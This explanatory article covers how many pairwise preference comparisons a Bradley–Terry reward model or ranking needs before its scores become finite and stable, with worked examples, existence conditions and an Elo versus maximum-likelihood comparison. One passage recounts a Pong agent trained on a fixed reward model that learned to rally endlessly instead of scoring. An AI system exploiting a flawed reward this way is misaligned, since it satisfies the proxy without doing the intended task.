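# How many preference comparisons are needed before a reward model's rankings stabilise

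## Reward models, pairwise choices and what a stable ranking is

A reward model is a neural network that assigns a single score to a response to a prompt. Developers train it to give higher scores to the responses people prefer, and use it in place of human judgement where asking a person every time would cost too much. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of training chat assistants, a language model (the "policy") writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls the reward model a proxy objective for this reason. Developers also use reward models to filter large sets of training data and for best-of-N sampling, where they draw N responses and keep the one with the highest score.

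The scores are learned from comparisons in which a person or an AI judge looks at two responses to the same prompt and chooses one. With too few comparisons, the scores order responses partly by luck, and another batch of labels would reorder them. Collecting too many is expensive, since Lambert reports that even a smaller contract for human preference data costs about $500,000.

### What one comparison looks like

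Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) take an example from the public PRISM dataset in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey that shares its title with Lambert's book. A person asked who the South African president is. One model answered Jacob Zuma. The other named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source, and the person preferred that answer.

Many interfaces collect more than a choice between two responses. A common format is a five-point scale from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better". Some early projects used eight points, which rules out ties. Lambert notes that developers reduced even the eight-point answers to binary labels before training. These labels are also relative, so the chosen response may be wrong, but less wrong than the other.

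A single choice is also noisy. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days, without seeing their earlier answers, and preferred the same response 68% of the time. The rate was 74% where they had first said "much better" and 59% where they had said "slightly better". With only 75 comparisons, the overall rate could easily be off by ten percentage points.

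### Why people choose and do not grade

People grade inconsistently, so grades may not carry more information than choices in practice, even though two grades can be turned into a choice and not the reverse. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and Atari players from human judgements of short video clips. They said they used comparisons mainly because people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores.

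Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, measured how comparing items differs from grading them in accuracy and speed. They ran seven tasks on a crowdsourcing site, with 100 workers per task, and randomly assigned each worker to compare items or grade them. They then converted the grades into choices and counted errors. For the areas of circles, graders got the order wrong 17% of the time and comparers 6%. For distances between cities, the rates were 20% and 17%. Comparing was faster on all seven tasks and more accurate on six. The exception was rating advertising tag-lines, where "error" meant disagreement between workers and the rates were 42% for graders and 44% for comparers.

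Different people did the choosing and the grading in those comparisons. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had the same experts do both for the same 150 Chinese paintings. Agreement among the experts, measured by Kendall's W (1 means identical rankings), was 0.795 when they chose between paintings and 0.697 when they graded them. Grading produced less agreement partly because each grader uses the scale in their own way. A coarse scale also hides differences. As *HelpSteer2-Preference* points out, two responses can both earn a 3 for helpfulness even though one is preferable.

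Pairwise comparison has drawbacks. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), which is about AI judges, warns that comparing two responses side by side can amplify unimportant differences of tone or style, brings out biases towards longer answers or towards the response in a particular position, and can produce circular preferences. If every judge shares a bias, extra comparisons don't remove it, and the ranking settles on the wrong order. A choice also doesn't show how good either response is in absolute terms, so Zhao and colleagues used grades to set the scale of a ranking that the choices had produced.

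### The Bradley–Terry model and the training loss

To get from choices to scores one needs an assumption about how the two relate. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model. Suppose response A has score a and response B has score b. Then

P(A preferred to B) = e^a / (e^a + e^b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b)).

Dividing top and bottom by e^a gives the second form. The function 1 / (1 + e^−z) is the logistic function, usually written σ(z), so the model is P = σ(a − b). The chance is 50% when the scores are equal and 1 / (1 + 0.368), or 73%, when a exceeds b by 1.

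Elo ratings, the chess scores updated after each game, use the same curve as the Bradley–Terry model but in different units. Ascent Stats' *Converting Bradley-Terry model parameters to Elo ratings* gives the Elo convention that a 400-point difference means odds of 10 to 1. A difference of one Bradley–Terry unit means odds of e to 1, so one unit equals 400 / ln 10, or about 174 Elo points.

| Score gap | Elo points | Chance p that the better response wins | p(1 − p) |
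|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 0.250 |
| 0.5 | 87 | 62% | 0.235 |
| 1 | 174 | 73% | 0.197 |
| 2 | 347 | 88% | 0.105 |
| 3 | 521 | 95% | 0.045 |

Arena, the public site where visitors vote between the answers of two AI models, multiplies its coefficients by 400 and adds 1,000, which it calls "purely cosmetic". Multiplying by 400 gives Elo points only if the scores use base-10 logarithms. The scores above use natural logarithms, so the same conversion would make every gap 2.3 times its size in Elo points.

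Fitting the model means finding the scores under which the observed choices are most probable, the maximum-likelihood estimate. The probability of a whole set of independent choices is a product, so it is easier to work with its logarithm:

log-likelihood = sum over all comparisons of log σ(winner's score − loser's score).

A reward model replaces the list of free scores with a network's output r(x, y) for prompt x and response y. The standard training loss for one comparison is

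loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)) = log(1 + e^(r(x, rejected) − r(x, chosen))).

Lambert gives both forms because both appear in published code. Averaged over the dataset, the loss is the negative log-likelihood divided by the number of comparisons, so minimising it maximises the likelihood. The loss on a single comparison is 0.31 if the network scores the chosen response 1 point above the rejected one, 0.69 if it scores the two equally, and 1.31 if it scores the chosen response 1 point below.

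Tournaments and reward models use the same formula for different problems. In a tournament, each player has a separate score. A reward model, as *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) stresses, is one function that has to score every prompt–response pair, so a comparison on one prompt shifts the scores of responses that nobody has compared. Results about fixed lists therefore need extra work before they apply to reward models.

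### Adding a constant changes nothing

Adding a constant, such as 5, to every score leaves the gap between A and B unchanged, because (a + 5) − (b + 5) = a − b. The predicted probabilities and the likelihood also stay the same, so comparisons can only determine differences between scores. Researchers fix the constant by convention. Shah and colleagues require the scores to sum to zero, and Christiano and colleagues rescaled their rewards to a mean of zero.

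For a reward model, the constant can differ between prompts, because people compare responses to the same prompt. Adding any function of the prompt alone, c(x), to r(x, y) leaves the loss unchanged. As *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) explains, this doesn't affect accuracy on same-prompt pairs or which responses best-of-N picks. But if someone pools responses to many prompts and keeps the highest-scoring ones, c(x) affects which prompts those responses come from.

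One test used six reward models to score responses in HelpSteer, a public dataset with human helpfulness ratings from 0 to 4, and kept the top 30% by score. Subtracting from each score the model's average score on separate reference responses to the same prompt did not change the order within any prompt, but it replaced 23% to 50% of the selected responses and lowered the selection's mean helpfulness rating by 0.07 to 0.33 points.

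The direction of that result is a little surprising. Three of the six models were trained on pairwise preferences with a loss that does not constrain the offsets, yet their raw offsets evidently carried some information about quality. This is presumably a by-product of using one network for all prompts. The loss does not guarantee it, and collecting more same-prompt comparisons would not change that. Anyone who needs scores comparable across prompts should collect some ratings as well. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski added each prompt's average rating as a training target, the ratings of the selected responses rose by about 0.1 points.

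### The comparison graph and λ₂

How much we can learn from a set of comparisons depends on which pairs it covers. The comparison graph has a point for each item and a link between any two items that someone has compared. For three responses, A, B and C, comparing A with B and B with C gives a chain, and adding a comparison of A with C closes it into a triangle. If we compare only A with B, C has no links, and we can't calculate where it ranks.

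The Laplacian matrix contains the same information in numerical form. Each diagonal entry is the number of comparisons an item has taken part in, and each off-diagonal entry is minus the number of comparisons between two items. The rows are (1, −1, 0), (−1, 2, −1) and (0, −1, 1) for the chain, and (2, −1, −1), (−1, 2, −1) and (−1, −1, 2) for the triangle.

The useful summary of the matrix is its second-smallest eigenvalue, λ₂, also known as the algebraic connectivity. It equals the smallest possible sum of squared score differences over all links when the items' scores sum to zero and the squares of the scores sum to one. For the chain, the scores 0.71, 0 and −0.71 give the smallest sum, 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. In the triangle, the link between A and C adds 2 to the sum for the same scores, and λ₂ is 3. When C has no links, the scores 0.41, 0.41 and −0.82 give a sum of 0, so λ₂ is 0.

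So a small λ₂ means that the comparisons give little information about some pattern of score differences. The triangle used three comparisons and the chain two. Shah and colleagues adjust for such differences by dividing λ₂ by the number of comparisons, which gives 1 for the triangle and 0.5 for the chain. Their upper bound on the error of the fitted scores has this scaled λ₂ in the denominator.

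### Fisher information

λ₂ as just described treats all comparisons alike. They are not alike, because a choice with a foregone result says little about the size of the gap. Fisher information measures this. For one comparison under the Bradley–Terry model it is proportional to p(1 − p), the last column of the table above, which peaks at 0.25 for an even match. Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* draws the practical lesson that pairs with uncertain outcomes contribute most.

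Suppose A, B and C have true scores 1, 0 and −2. Comparing A with B once gives 0.197 units of Fisher information about the gap between their scores. Comparing B with C gives 0.105, and comparing A with C, whose scores are 3 apart, gives only 0.045. It takes more than four comparisons of A with C to match the information from one comparison of A with B. Chen, Gao and Zhang (2021) show in *Optimal Full Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons* that the information falls exponentially as the gap widens.

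Weighting each link by p(1 − p) instead of 1 turns the Laplacian into the Fisher information of the whole set of comparisons. For the triangle with these scores, λ₂ drops to 0.21, which is lower than the 0.25 for a chain of three equally good responses, even though the chain has one fewer link. However, the lost information is about the size of the gaps between scores. The order of A and C is hardly in doubt, since A wins 95% of the time.

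### Four things "stable" can mean

People who say that a ranking has stabilised may mean any of these:

- finite, unique scores exist (unique up to the constant);
- the full order has stopped changing;
- the top few have stopped changing;
- the response that best-of-N or a trained policy would pick has stopped changing.

The full order, the top two and the best response each take a different number of comparisons to establish. For example, five responses to one prompt might have true scores of 2.0, 1.0, 0.30, 0.25 and −1.0. The full order is the hardest to establish because the third and fourth responses are only 0.05 apart. People prefer the better of those two 51% of the time, so it takes a great many comparisons to tell which it is. The top two are much easier to identify because second and third place are 0.7 apart. The best response is easier still because first and second place are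 1.0 apart.

The theory has the same structure. In *Simple, Robust and Optimal Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015), the difficulty of finding the top k items depends on how far item k is above item k + 1, and getting the full order right means getting the top k right for every k. *Partial Recovery for Top-k Ranking* (2020) relaxes the target to allow some errors, such as one or two wrong entries in a top ten.

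The existence of finite scores is a separate condition from those on this ladder. It requires a chain of wins from every response to every other, which the next section covers. A response that has won all its comparisons has no finite score, because raising its score always improves the fit, yet it may be the only response whose rank is not in doubt.

The quality of a reward model's top choices can stabilise while its rankings are still changing. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained two versions of a small reward model that ordered 16% of same-prompt pairs differently, about the same as the 15% to 19% they saw when they retrained one configuration. When each version chose the best of four responses, the mean ratings of its choices differed by only 0.02 points, which was not distinguishable from zero, although the individual choices may well have differed.

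A reward model can rank the responses in its comparison set stably and still produce a bad policy, because training moves the policy towards responses outside that set. When Christiano and colleagues collected all their comparisons of clips at the start of training, one agent playing Pong learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so it rallied endlessly.

The usual measure of change is the rank correlation between the rankings before and after new data is added, which is 1 if the order is the same and −1 if it is reversed. Kendall's tau is calculated from the share of pairs that have swapped. If A, B, C becomes A, C, B, one pair in three has swapped, and tau is 1 − 2 × 1/3, or 0.33. Spearman's correlation uses each item's change in rank and gives 0.5 here. By the formula for tau, the 15% to 19% disagreement between retrained models corresponds to roughly 0.6 to 0.7.

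How stable a ranking looks depends on whether one varies the pairs or the judges. Zhao and colleagues had five experts judge 612 of the 1,225 possible pairs in each category of 50 paintings. In a proxy subsampling study, rankings from 612 pairs had a Spearman correlation of 0.986 with rankings from all 1,225. When they split the experts into two groups, the correlation between the groups' rankings was 0.836. The figures come from different checks, but they suggest that different judges would change the ranking, while more pairs would barely change it.

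Rank correlation also weighs every swap equally, wherever it occurs in the ranking. If the first and second of 50 items change places, tau is still 0.998, but best-of-50 selects a different item.

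## Checking that the comparisons determine a ranking at all

Before asking how accurate a set of scores is, we should check that the comparisons determine the scores at all. Some datasets leave part of the ranking undetermined, and others push a score towards infinity. Fitting software often still returns numbers in both cases.

Zermelo published the condition behind this check in 1929, in work on rating chess players from an unfinished tournament, and Ford proved it again in 1957. Hunter (2004), in *MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models*, gives Ford's version: however we split the items into two non-empty groups, each group must contain an item that has beaten an item in the other. The maximum-likelihood scores are finite and unique up to the constant if and only if this condition holds.

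With 100 items there are about 6 × 10²⁹ splits, too many to check one by one. Instead, we can draw an arrow from the winner to the loser of each comparison. The condition holds exactly when we can get from any item to any other by following arrows, which is what "strongly connected" means.

### Why a score runs off to infinity

Suppose one group of items has won all its comparisons with a second group, which contains all the other items. Adding 1 to every score in the first group leaves the score differences within both groups unchanged, but it widens the winner's lead in every comparison between them, so log σ(winner's score − loser's score) goes up. We can repeat this forever, and the likelihood keeps rising without reaching a maximum. If the two groups have never been compared, adding 1 doesn't change the likelihood, so infinitely many sets of scores fit equally well.

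When the condition holds, the likelihood peaks at finite scores. If the scores kept spreading apart, a widening gap would separate an upper group from a lower one, and the condition guarantees that a lower item has beaten an upper one at least once. For a large gap, the log-probability of that upset is roughly minus the gap, so it falls without limit. No other comparison can offset this fall, because a log-probability is never above zero. There is only one peak because, once the comparison graph is connected, the log-likelihood curves downwards in every direction that changes the score differences.

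### Three cases with four responses

Suppose people compare four responses to one prompt, A, B, C and D, only in two pairs. They compare A with B three times and prefer A twice, then compare C with D three times and prefer C twice. The fitted score gap is ln 2, or 0.69, in both pairs. But adding any constant to the scores of both A and B leaves the likelihood unchanged, so the orders A, B, C, D and C, D, A, B fit equally well. More comparisons within each pair would measure the two gaps more precisely, but would not determine how the pairs rank against each other. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (Bong and Rinaldo, 2022) states that no amount of data can determine the order of items across groups that are never compared with each other.

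People compare responses to the same prompt and never across prompts, so a preference dataset contains many groups of responses with no comparisons between them. The check therefore applies to each prompt's responses separately. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, say that a global ranking of separately scored items requires a connected comparison graph. A reward model scores all responses with one function, so it needs an analogous condition on their features instead.

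In the second case, A beats B, B beats C, C beats A, and A beats D, once each. The comparison graph is now connected, but D has no win. The first three are level by symmetry, so set their scores to 0 and lower D's:

| D's score | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|
| 0 | −2.77 |
| −2 | −2.21 |
| −5 | −2.09 |
| towards −∞ | towards −2.08 |

The likelihood keeps rising as D's score falls, so D has no finite score. Its rank is still clear, because the only evidence about D puts it last.

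In the third case, D beats A in a rematch. Every response can now reach every other along a chain of wins, so all the scores are finite. They are all equal, because A and D have each beaten the other once. A single label has moved D from infinitely far below the others to a tie with them. If D had lost 99 comparisons with A and won one, the gap between their scores would be ln 99, or about 4.6. Finite scores mean that the model can be fitted, but the ranking may still be very unstable.

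The scores of A, B and C are finite only because the preferences among them form a circle. If A had beaten C, all the comparisons would agree with the order A, B, C, D, and the gap between any two responses that had met would be infinite. Statisticians call this complete separation. A judge who always follows one fixed order will never satisfy the condition, however many comparisons we collect. An AI judge that gives the same answer every time could easily behave like this, so the check can fail because the labels are very consistent as well as because there are too few of them.

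### Running the check, and what to do when it fails

Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, turn the condition into a procedure that also shows which parts of the ranking survive:

1. Draw an arrow from the winner to the loser of every comparison.
2. For each item, list all the items you can reach by following arrows.
3. Put two items in the same group if each can reach the other. These groups are the strongly connected components.
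4. If there is only one group, the condition holds. If there are several, fit scores within each group and use the arrows between groups to order them.

The second step uses a standard algorithm whose running time grows with the cube of the number of items. For 1,000 items this is about a billion operations, which is manageable, and there are faster algorithms for finding the components. The result for any two items I and J is one of the following.

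| Chains of wins | Fitted chance that I beats J | What we can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| From I to J and from J to I | Between 0 and 1 | A finite score gap |
| Only from I to J | 1 | I ranks above J, by an unknown amount |
| Neither | Anything from 0 to 1 | Nothing about their order |

In the first case above, there are two groups with no order between them. In the second, A, B and C form one group, and D forms another ranked below it. Wu, Junker and Niezink (2022), in *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models*, likewise recommend analysing the groups separately when the condition fails.

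People who skip the check may notice only that fitting is slow. According to Butler and Whelan, when a fitting routine hits its iteration limit, it is usually because some of the estimates don't exist. The routine may still print large finite scores, but their size depends on when it stopped.

A partial ranking can also depend on very little data. Suppose the two separate pairs are joined by one comparison, in which A beats C. A chain of wins now leads from A and B to C and D, and none leads back, so the procedure gives the full order A, B, C, D. If C had won that comparison, the order would be C, D, A, B. The fitted chance of 1 in the table describes the best fit to the data and does not imply near-certainty about the next comparison. When the order of two groups depends this heavily on one comparison, the obvious remedy is to collect more comparisons between them.

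### What a penalty or a prior does

Adding a penalty on extreme scores is a common way to prevent infinite ones. A prior, meaning an assumption about the scores made before seeing the data, has the same effect. With a suitable penalty, the software always returns a ranking, even for items that no comparisons connect.

*Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (Yan, 2014) discusses an earlier method that adds a small fraction of a win, ε, in both directions to every pair of items. This makes the graph of wins strongly connected whatever the data. Yan applies the method to the same results as those just described, where A leads B by two wins to one, C leads D by two to one, and A has beaten C once. The resulting order is A, B, C, D with ε = 0.1 and A, C, B, D with ε = 0.5. Nobody has compared B with C, and the analyst's choice of ε determines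 their order.

Yan's alternative is to add ε only to pairs that someone has compared. These four items then rank A, B, C, D at every value of ε tried, from 0.001 to 2. If A's fitted strength (e to the power of its score) is set to 1, B's is (1 + ε)/(2 + ε) and C's is ε/(1 + ε), so B ranks above C for any positive ε. The comparisons therefore determine the order here, but the gap in score between A and C depends almost entirely on the penalty. It is ln((1 + ε)/ε), which is 6.9 for ε = 0.001, 2.4 for ε = 0.1 and 0.4 for ε = 2.

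Yan also proves that this version has a unique solution exactly when the comparison graph is connected. This seems better, because it still has no unique solution when groups have never been compared with each other, and we then have no evidence for ranking one group against another.

The more familiar penalty on the sum of squared scores does not fail there, because it centres each unconnected group on zero. Suppose A beats B in nine comparisons out of ten, C beats D in two out of three, and there are no other comparisons. With a light penalty, the scores are about 1.1 for A, 0.35 for C, −0.35 for D and −1.1 for B. A comes first and B last, although nobody has compared either of them with C or D. This order depends on the assumption that the two pairs are equally good on average, which may be reasonable if someone assigned responses to pairs at random, but not if one pair came from a much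 stronger language model. Running the check on the raw comparisons, before adding any penalty, shows whether a ranking depends on such an assumption.

### How many comparisons make the condition likely

We can't run the check until we have the comparison results, but we can calculate in advance how likely a planned dataset is to pass. We write d for the number of items and n for the number of comparisons.

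Start with connecting the graph. If we draw pairs at random, the usual obstacle is an item that never comes up. Each item takes part in 2n/d comparisons on average, so the chance of missing a particular item is about e^(−2n/d), and the expected number of missed items is d times that. It falls to 1 when

n = (d/2) ln d,

which is 230 comparisons for 100 items. Han, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Asymptotic Theory of Sparse Bradley–Terry Model*, give the same threshold from the theory of random graphs. Below it, a large graph is almost certainly in pieces. At 230 comparisons the chance of a connected graph is still only about 37%, and getting it to 95% takes about 380. (A planned chain needs just 99, though it has other weaknesses.)

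To determine a ranking, the comparisons must connect all the items, and every item must win at least once and lose at least once. Han and colleagues simulated 1,000 equally good items with about seven comparisons per item, the threshold for connecting them, and all 1,000 repetitions failed the Zermelo–Ford condition.

If each pair among 100 equally good items is compared once with probability 0.1, there will be about 495 comparisons, or ten per item. The probability that a given item is compared with a given opponent and loses is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. The probability that the item loses to none of its 99 possible opponents is therefore 0.95⁹⁹, or about 0.6%, and the probability that it never wins is the same. Across all 100 items, we should expect about 1.25 with no losses or no wins, and the chance of at least one is about 1 − e^(−1.25), or 71%.

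Han and colleagues simulated this design 5,000 times, and the condition failed in 70% of the runs. With about 21 comparisons per item, or 1,062 in total, the calculation and the simulation both give a failure rate of 0.3%. For equally good items, then, nearly all failures come from a single item winning or losing all its comparisons. The same calculation suggests that about 800 comparisons, or 16 per item, would lower the failure rate to 5%.

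Most prompts have far fewer than 100 responses, and for those we can count the possible outcomes directly. If we compare every pair of four equally good responses once, which takes six comparisons, the condition fails 63% of the time. Two full rounds reduce this to 12%, and three reduce it to 1.6%. With only one comparison per prompt, the condition always fails because the losing response has no wins. Anyone who wants separate finite scores for the responses to each prompt needs to plan for repeated rounds.

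### Guarantees from theory

These calculations assume equally good items and a particular way of choosing pairs. Theorems cover more general cases, but they are conservative and many give no usable constants. Simons and Yao (1999), in *Asymptotics when the number of parameters tends to infinity*, studied tournaments in which every pair meets the same number of times. They showed that the condition holds with a probability approaching 1 as the number of items grows, provided the dynamic range does not grow too fast. Han and colleagues extended this to randomly chosen pairs. Their result requires the average number of comparisons per item to grow faster than M ln d, where M is the ratio of the largest strength to the smallest (e to the power of the dynamic range).

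Bong and Rinaldo have the most useful theorem for planning, because it has explicit numbers and applies to any comparison graph. Take the Fisher information of the whole set of comparisons, divide it by n, and find its λ₂. If

λ₂ ≥ 2 ln d / n,

then the condition fails with probability at most 2/√d.

In the proof, the chance that no item outside a given group has beaten any item in it shrinks exponentially with the Fisher information in the comparisons across that split. A large λ₂ guarantees plenty of information across every split. Bong and Rinaldo then add up these chances over all the splits, which gives an upper limit on the chance that this happens for at least one split.

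For 100 equally good items with comparisons spread evenly over all pairs, the plain Laplacian divided by n has λ₂ = 2/99. Every comparison carries a weight of p(1 − p) = 0.25, so λ₂ of the Fisher information is 1/198. The theorem then requires

n ≥ 2 × 198 × ln 100 ≈ 1,824,

and the bound on failure is 2/√100, or 0.2.

The figure of 1,824 comparisons is not a good target, for two reasons. First, 100 items have 4,950 pairs, so a real design of that size leaves pairs out. This makes λ₂ somewhat lower, and more comparisons are needed to meet the requirement. Second, the 20% bound on the chance of failure is very loose, since random pairs failed only 0.3% of the time with 1,062 comparisons. The bound adds up the failure chances of all the splits, which counts many failures more than once. For sets of four or fewer items, the theorem gives no information, because its bound of 2/√d is at least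 1.

### The effect of a wide dynamic range

The upsets that the condition depends on are rare when some items are much better than others. Bong and Rinaldo allow for this by replacing the weight of 0.25 with M/(1 + M)², which is the value of p(1 − p) when the best item is compared with the worst. The table gives the resulting requirement for 100 items, next to the failure rates from Han and colleagues' simulations.

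| Dynamic range | M | M/(1 + M)² | Comparisons that satisfy the theorem | Failures with 1,062 random comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.250 | 1,824 | 0.3% |
| 2.3 | 10 | 0.083 | 5,517 | 7% |
| 4.6 | 100 | 0.0098 | 46,508 | 48% |

Both columns rise steeply, but the theoretical one is far too pessimistic for wide ranges because it is calculated as if every comparison were between the best item and the worst. Han and colleagues recorded a failure rate of zero even at M = 100 when they compared every pair once, which takes 4,950 comparisons. A planner with rough guesses of the scores can get a better estimate by calculating λ₂ from the guessed p(1 − p) of each planned pair. Simulating the planned dataset a few thousand times and counting failures is simpler and probably more accurate.

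A single poor response has the same effect in a small set. Suppose three of the four responses to a prompt are equally good and the fourth is 2 units worse, which gives it an 88% chance of losing each comparison. After three full rounds, the chance that it has lost all nine of its comparisons is 0.88⁹, or about 32%. This hardly matters if the purpose is to pick the best response, and collecting more labels just to give the worst one a finite score would be wasteful.

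The comparisons are more likely to leave the ranking undetermined when whole groups of responses differ in quality and few comparisons link them. Suppose two language models each produce a set of responses. If the sets are equally good, six comparisons between them are enough to keep the chance that one set wins every comparison to about 3%. If every response in one set is 2 units better than every response in the other, it takes 24 to get that chance below 5%. Comparisons within each set don't reduce this risk.

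Yan, Xu and Yang (2011), in *Grouped Sparse Paired Comparisons in the Bradley-Terry Model*, simulated about 100 items split into groups arranged in a row. Each item was compared with every other item in its own group and in the neighbouring groups. With five groups, the condition never failed at M = 10 and failed 37% of the time at M = 100. With ten groups, the failure rates were 5% and 88%. Part of the increase from five groups to ten is due to fewer comparisons, since most items had about 29 opponents in the ten-group design and about 59 in the five-group design.

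Choosing pairs unevenly need not be a problem as long as every pair has some chance of selection. In *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*, Han, Luo and Xu (2026) give each pair its own probability of selection and let these probabilities vary without limit. For a bounded dynamic range, they prove that finite, unique scores exist with a probability approaching 1 as d grows, if d times the smallest probability grows faster than (ln d)². That is a factor of ln d above the connection threshold. Because the result is a limit for growing sets, it doesn't give the number of comparisons that a given set of 100 needs. It also doesn't cover designs like the row of groups, in which some pairs have no chance of being compared.

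## Fitting the scores by Elo updates or by maximum likelihood

Once we know that the comparisons determine a ranking, we can calculate the scores either by adjusting them after every comparison, as chess federations do with Elo ratings, or by fitting all the comparisons at once with maximum likelihood. Ordinary Elo ratings never settle, so someone who uses them to check a dataset may blame the data for instability that the method causes.

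### One Elo update

Suppose A is rated 1500 and B 1400. A 100-point lead gives A a 64% chance of winning. After the comparison, each rating changes by this rule:

new rating = old rating + K × (result − expected result).

The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K is a fixed number. *Elo Uncovered* (Boubdir, Kim and colleagues, 2023) gives the usual chess values of K as 16 for experienced players and 32 for novices. With K = 32, if B wins, A loses 32 × 0.64 = 20.5 points and B gains them. If A wins, only 11.5 points move from B to A, because that result is less surprising.

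An Elo update is a gradient step on the Bradley–Terry log-likelihood of one comparison, log p, where p is the model's predicted probability that the winner would win. The gradient is 1 − p for the winner's score and −(1 − p) for the loser's, so Elo raises the winner's rating by K(1 − p) points and lowers the loser's by the same amount. In Bradley–Terry units, the step size is about K/174, or 0.18 for K = 32.

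Each Elo update uses only one comparison, whereas maximum likelihood fits all of them together. At the maximum-likelihood scores, the slopes of all the comparisons add up to zero, but no single slope is zero, because each result is 0 or 1 and the prediction lies in between. An Elo update would therefore move the scores away from their maximum-likelihood values even if they started there. *am-ELO* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) makes the same connection between Elo and maximum likelihood, and notes that steps based on single samples rarely converge.

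### The order of the data matters

Suppose A and B both start at 1400 and win one comparison each, with K = 32. If A wins first, A leads by 32 points. B is then slightly less likely to win the second comparison, so its win moves each score by 17.5 points and leaves B ahead by 3 points. If B wins first, A finishes ahead by 3 points. Maximum likelihood gives A and B equal scores in either order.

The effect is much larger in long sequences because each new comparison reduces the influence of earlier ones. For two evenly matched items, a comparison loses half its influence after about 7 further comparisons at K = 32 and after about 60 at K = 4.

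### How far the ratings keep moving

We can calculate how much two equally good items go on fluctuating. Let D be their rating difference and p the predicted chance that A wins. Each comparison adds 2K(1 − p) to D if A wins and subtracts 2Kp if B wins. When D is small, the logistic curve is almost a straight line, with p ≈ 1/2 + D/695. Putting this into the update gives

new D = (1 − K/347) × D ± K,

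where plus and minus are equally likely. The bracket pulls D back towards zero, and the last term knocks it away again. After many comparisons the two effects balance, and the variance V of D stops changing:

V = (1 − K/347)² V + K².

Solving for V gives roughly 174 × K. At K = 32 the standard deviation of D is 76 points, and at K = 4 it is 26. The result doesn't depend on the number of comparisons, so D fluctuates as much after a million comparisons as after a thousand. For small K, about the same figure applies to any two items in a larger connected set.

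A maximum-likelihood fit becomes more precise as comparisons are added. After 1,000 comparisons between two equal items, the observed win rate has a standard error of 1.6 percentage points. Each percentage point corresponds to about 7 Elo points, so the standard error of the fitted gap is 11 Elo points. Elo updates with K = 32 are only as precise as a maximum-likelihood fit to 21 comparisons, and with K = 4 they match a fit to about 170.

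The table shows what this means for a ranking of two items. It treats the errors as normally distributed.

| Chance that the better item wins | True gap in Elo points | Wrong order, Elo with K = 32 | Wrong order, Elo with K = 4 | Wrong order, maximum likelihood on 1,000 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 7 | 46% | 40% | 26% |
| 55% | 35 | 32% | 9% | 0.07% |
| 60% | 70 | 18% | 0.4% | close to 0 |

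### Smaller steps and shuffled orders

Reducing K helps slowly, since the fluctuation falls with the square root of K, and it also makes the ratings slower to leave their starting values. It is better to start with a large K and shrink it. For two evenly matched items, K = 347/n at the nth comparison gives every comparison equal weight, and the rating difference becomes about as accurate as the maximum-likelihood estimate. In larger sets the right schedule depends on the comparison graph, and shrinking K too fast can make the ratings almost stop moving before they are accurate.

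The same applies to reward models, because their training also takes gradient steps on a few comparisons at a time. Lowering the learning rate towards zero by the end of training reduces this fluctuation.

The other common remedy is to replay the same comparisons in many shuffled orders and average the final ratings. Averaging over N orders divides the fluctuation by the square root of N, so 100 orders reduce it from 76 points to about 8. This reduces the noise from the order of the data, but not the error from having too few comparisons.

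Boubdir and colleagues tested shuffling on simulated data. They drew 1,000 results between two language models for each of several win rates, including the three in the table. They replayed each set in up to 10,000 orders, starting both models at 1400 each time, and varied K from 1 to 64. The ratings were stable at win rates of 60% or more. Near 50%, a single order often put the wrong model ahead, especially at high K. The averages levelled off beyond about 100 orders, and they recommend using at least that many.

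Human judgements on 400 prompts showed a similar pattern. Flan-T5-XXL beat Flan-T5-XL 64% of the time, and their ranking stayed the same across the settings. Two Dolly models split their comparisons 51 to 49, and their ratings were volatile when computed from a single ordering of the comparisons but steadier when averaged over 100 orderings with a small K.

In one of their simulations, A beat B 75% of the time, B beat C 51% of the time, and A and C were never compared. At K = 1, averaged over 100 orderings of the games, C finished 19 points above B, although B was the better model. This probably happened because the ratings had not yet settled, rather than because of a flaw in Elo itself. B loses points to A early on, and the games between B and C pass that loss on to C too slowly. Applying the expected updates for 1,000 games per pair puts C about 15 points above B, close to their result.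 At K = 16, B finished 8 points above C on average, close to the true gap of 7.

The standard errors on the K = 1 ratings were only about half a point, but they measured the variation between shuffles, and every shuffle shared the same bias. A small spread across shuffles is therefore no evidence that the ranking is right.

### Elo and maximum likelihood on real votes

*Ranking Unraveled* (Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) compared Elo, Bradley–Terry and two other methods on two sets of human votes. The Arena set had 244,978 comparisons of 57 language models, with between 954 and 30,416 per model. The SLAM set had 2,858 comparisons of 11 models, spread almost evenly.

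They looked at triples of models in which the first beat the second in most of their comparisons and the second likewise beat the third. On the Arena data, Bradley–Terry ranked 77% of these triples in that order, and Elo ranked 68%. On SLAM, the figures were 57% and 53%. They also ran Elo twice on SLAM with K = 25, averaging over 10,000 orderings of the comparisons each time, and two models still changed places between the runs. They conclude that Elo is unsuitable for ranking language models.

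The swap is weaker evidence than it sounds. At K = 25, scores fluctuate by about 67 points depending on the order of the comparisons, and averaging over 10,000 orders reduces this to 0.7. Two models that still change places must therefore be within a point or two of each other. About 520 comparisons per model are too few to separate scores that close, so any method that always ranks the same model first is only breaking a tie the same way each time.

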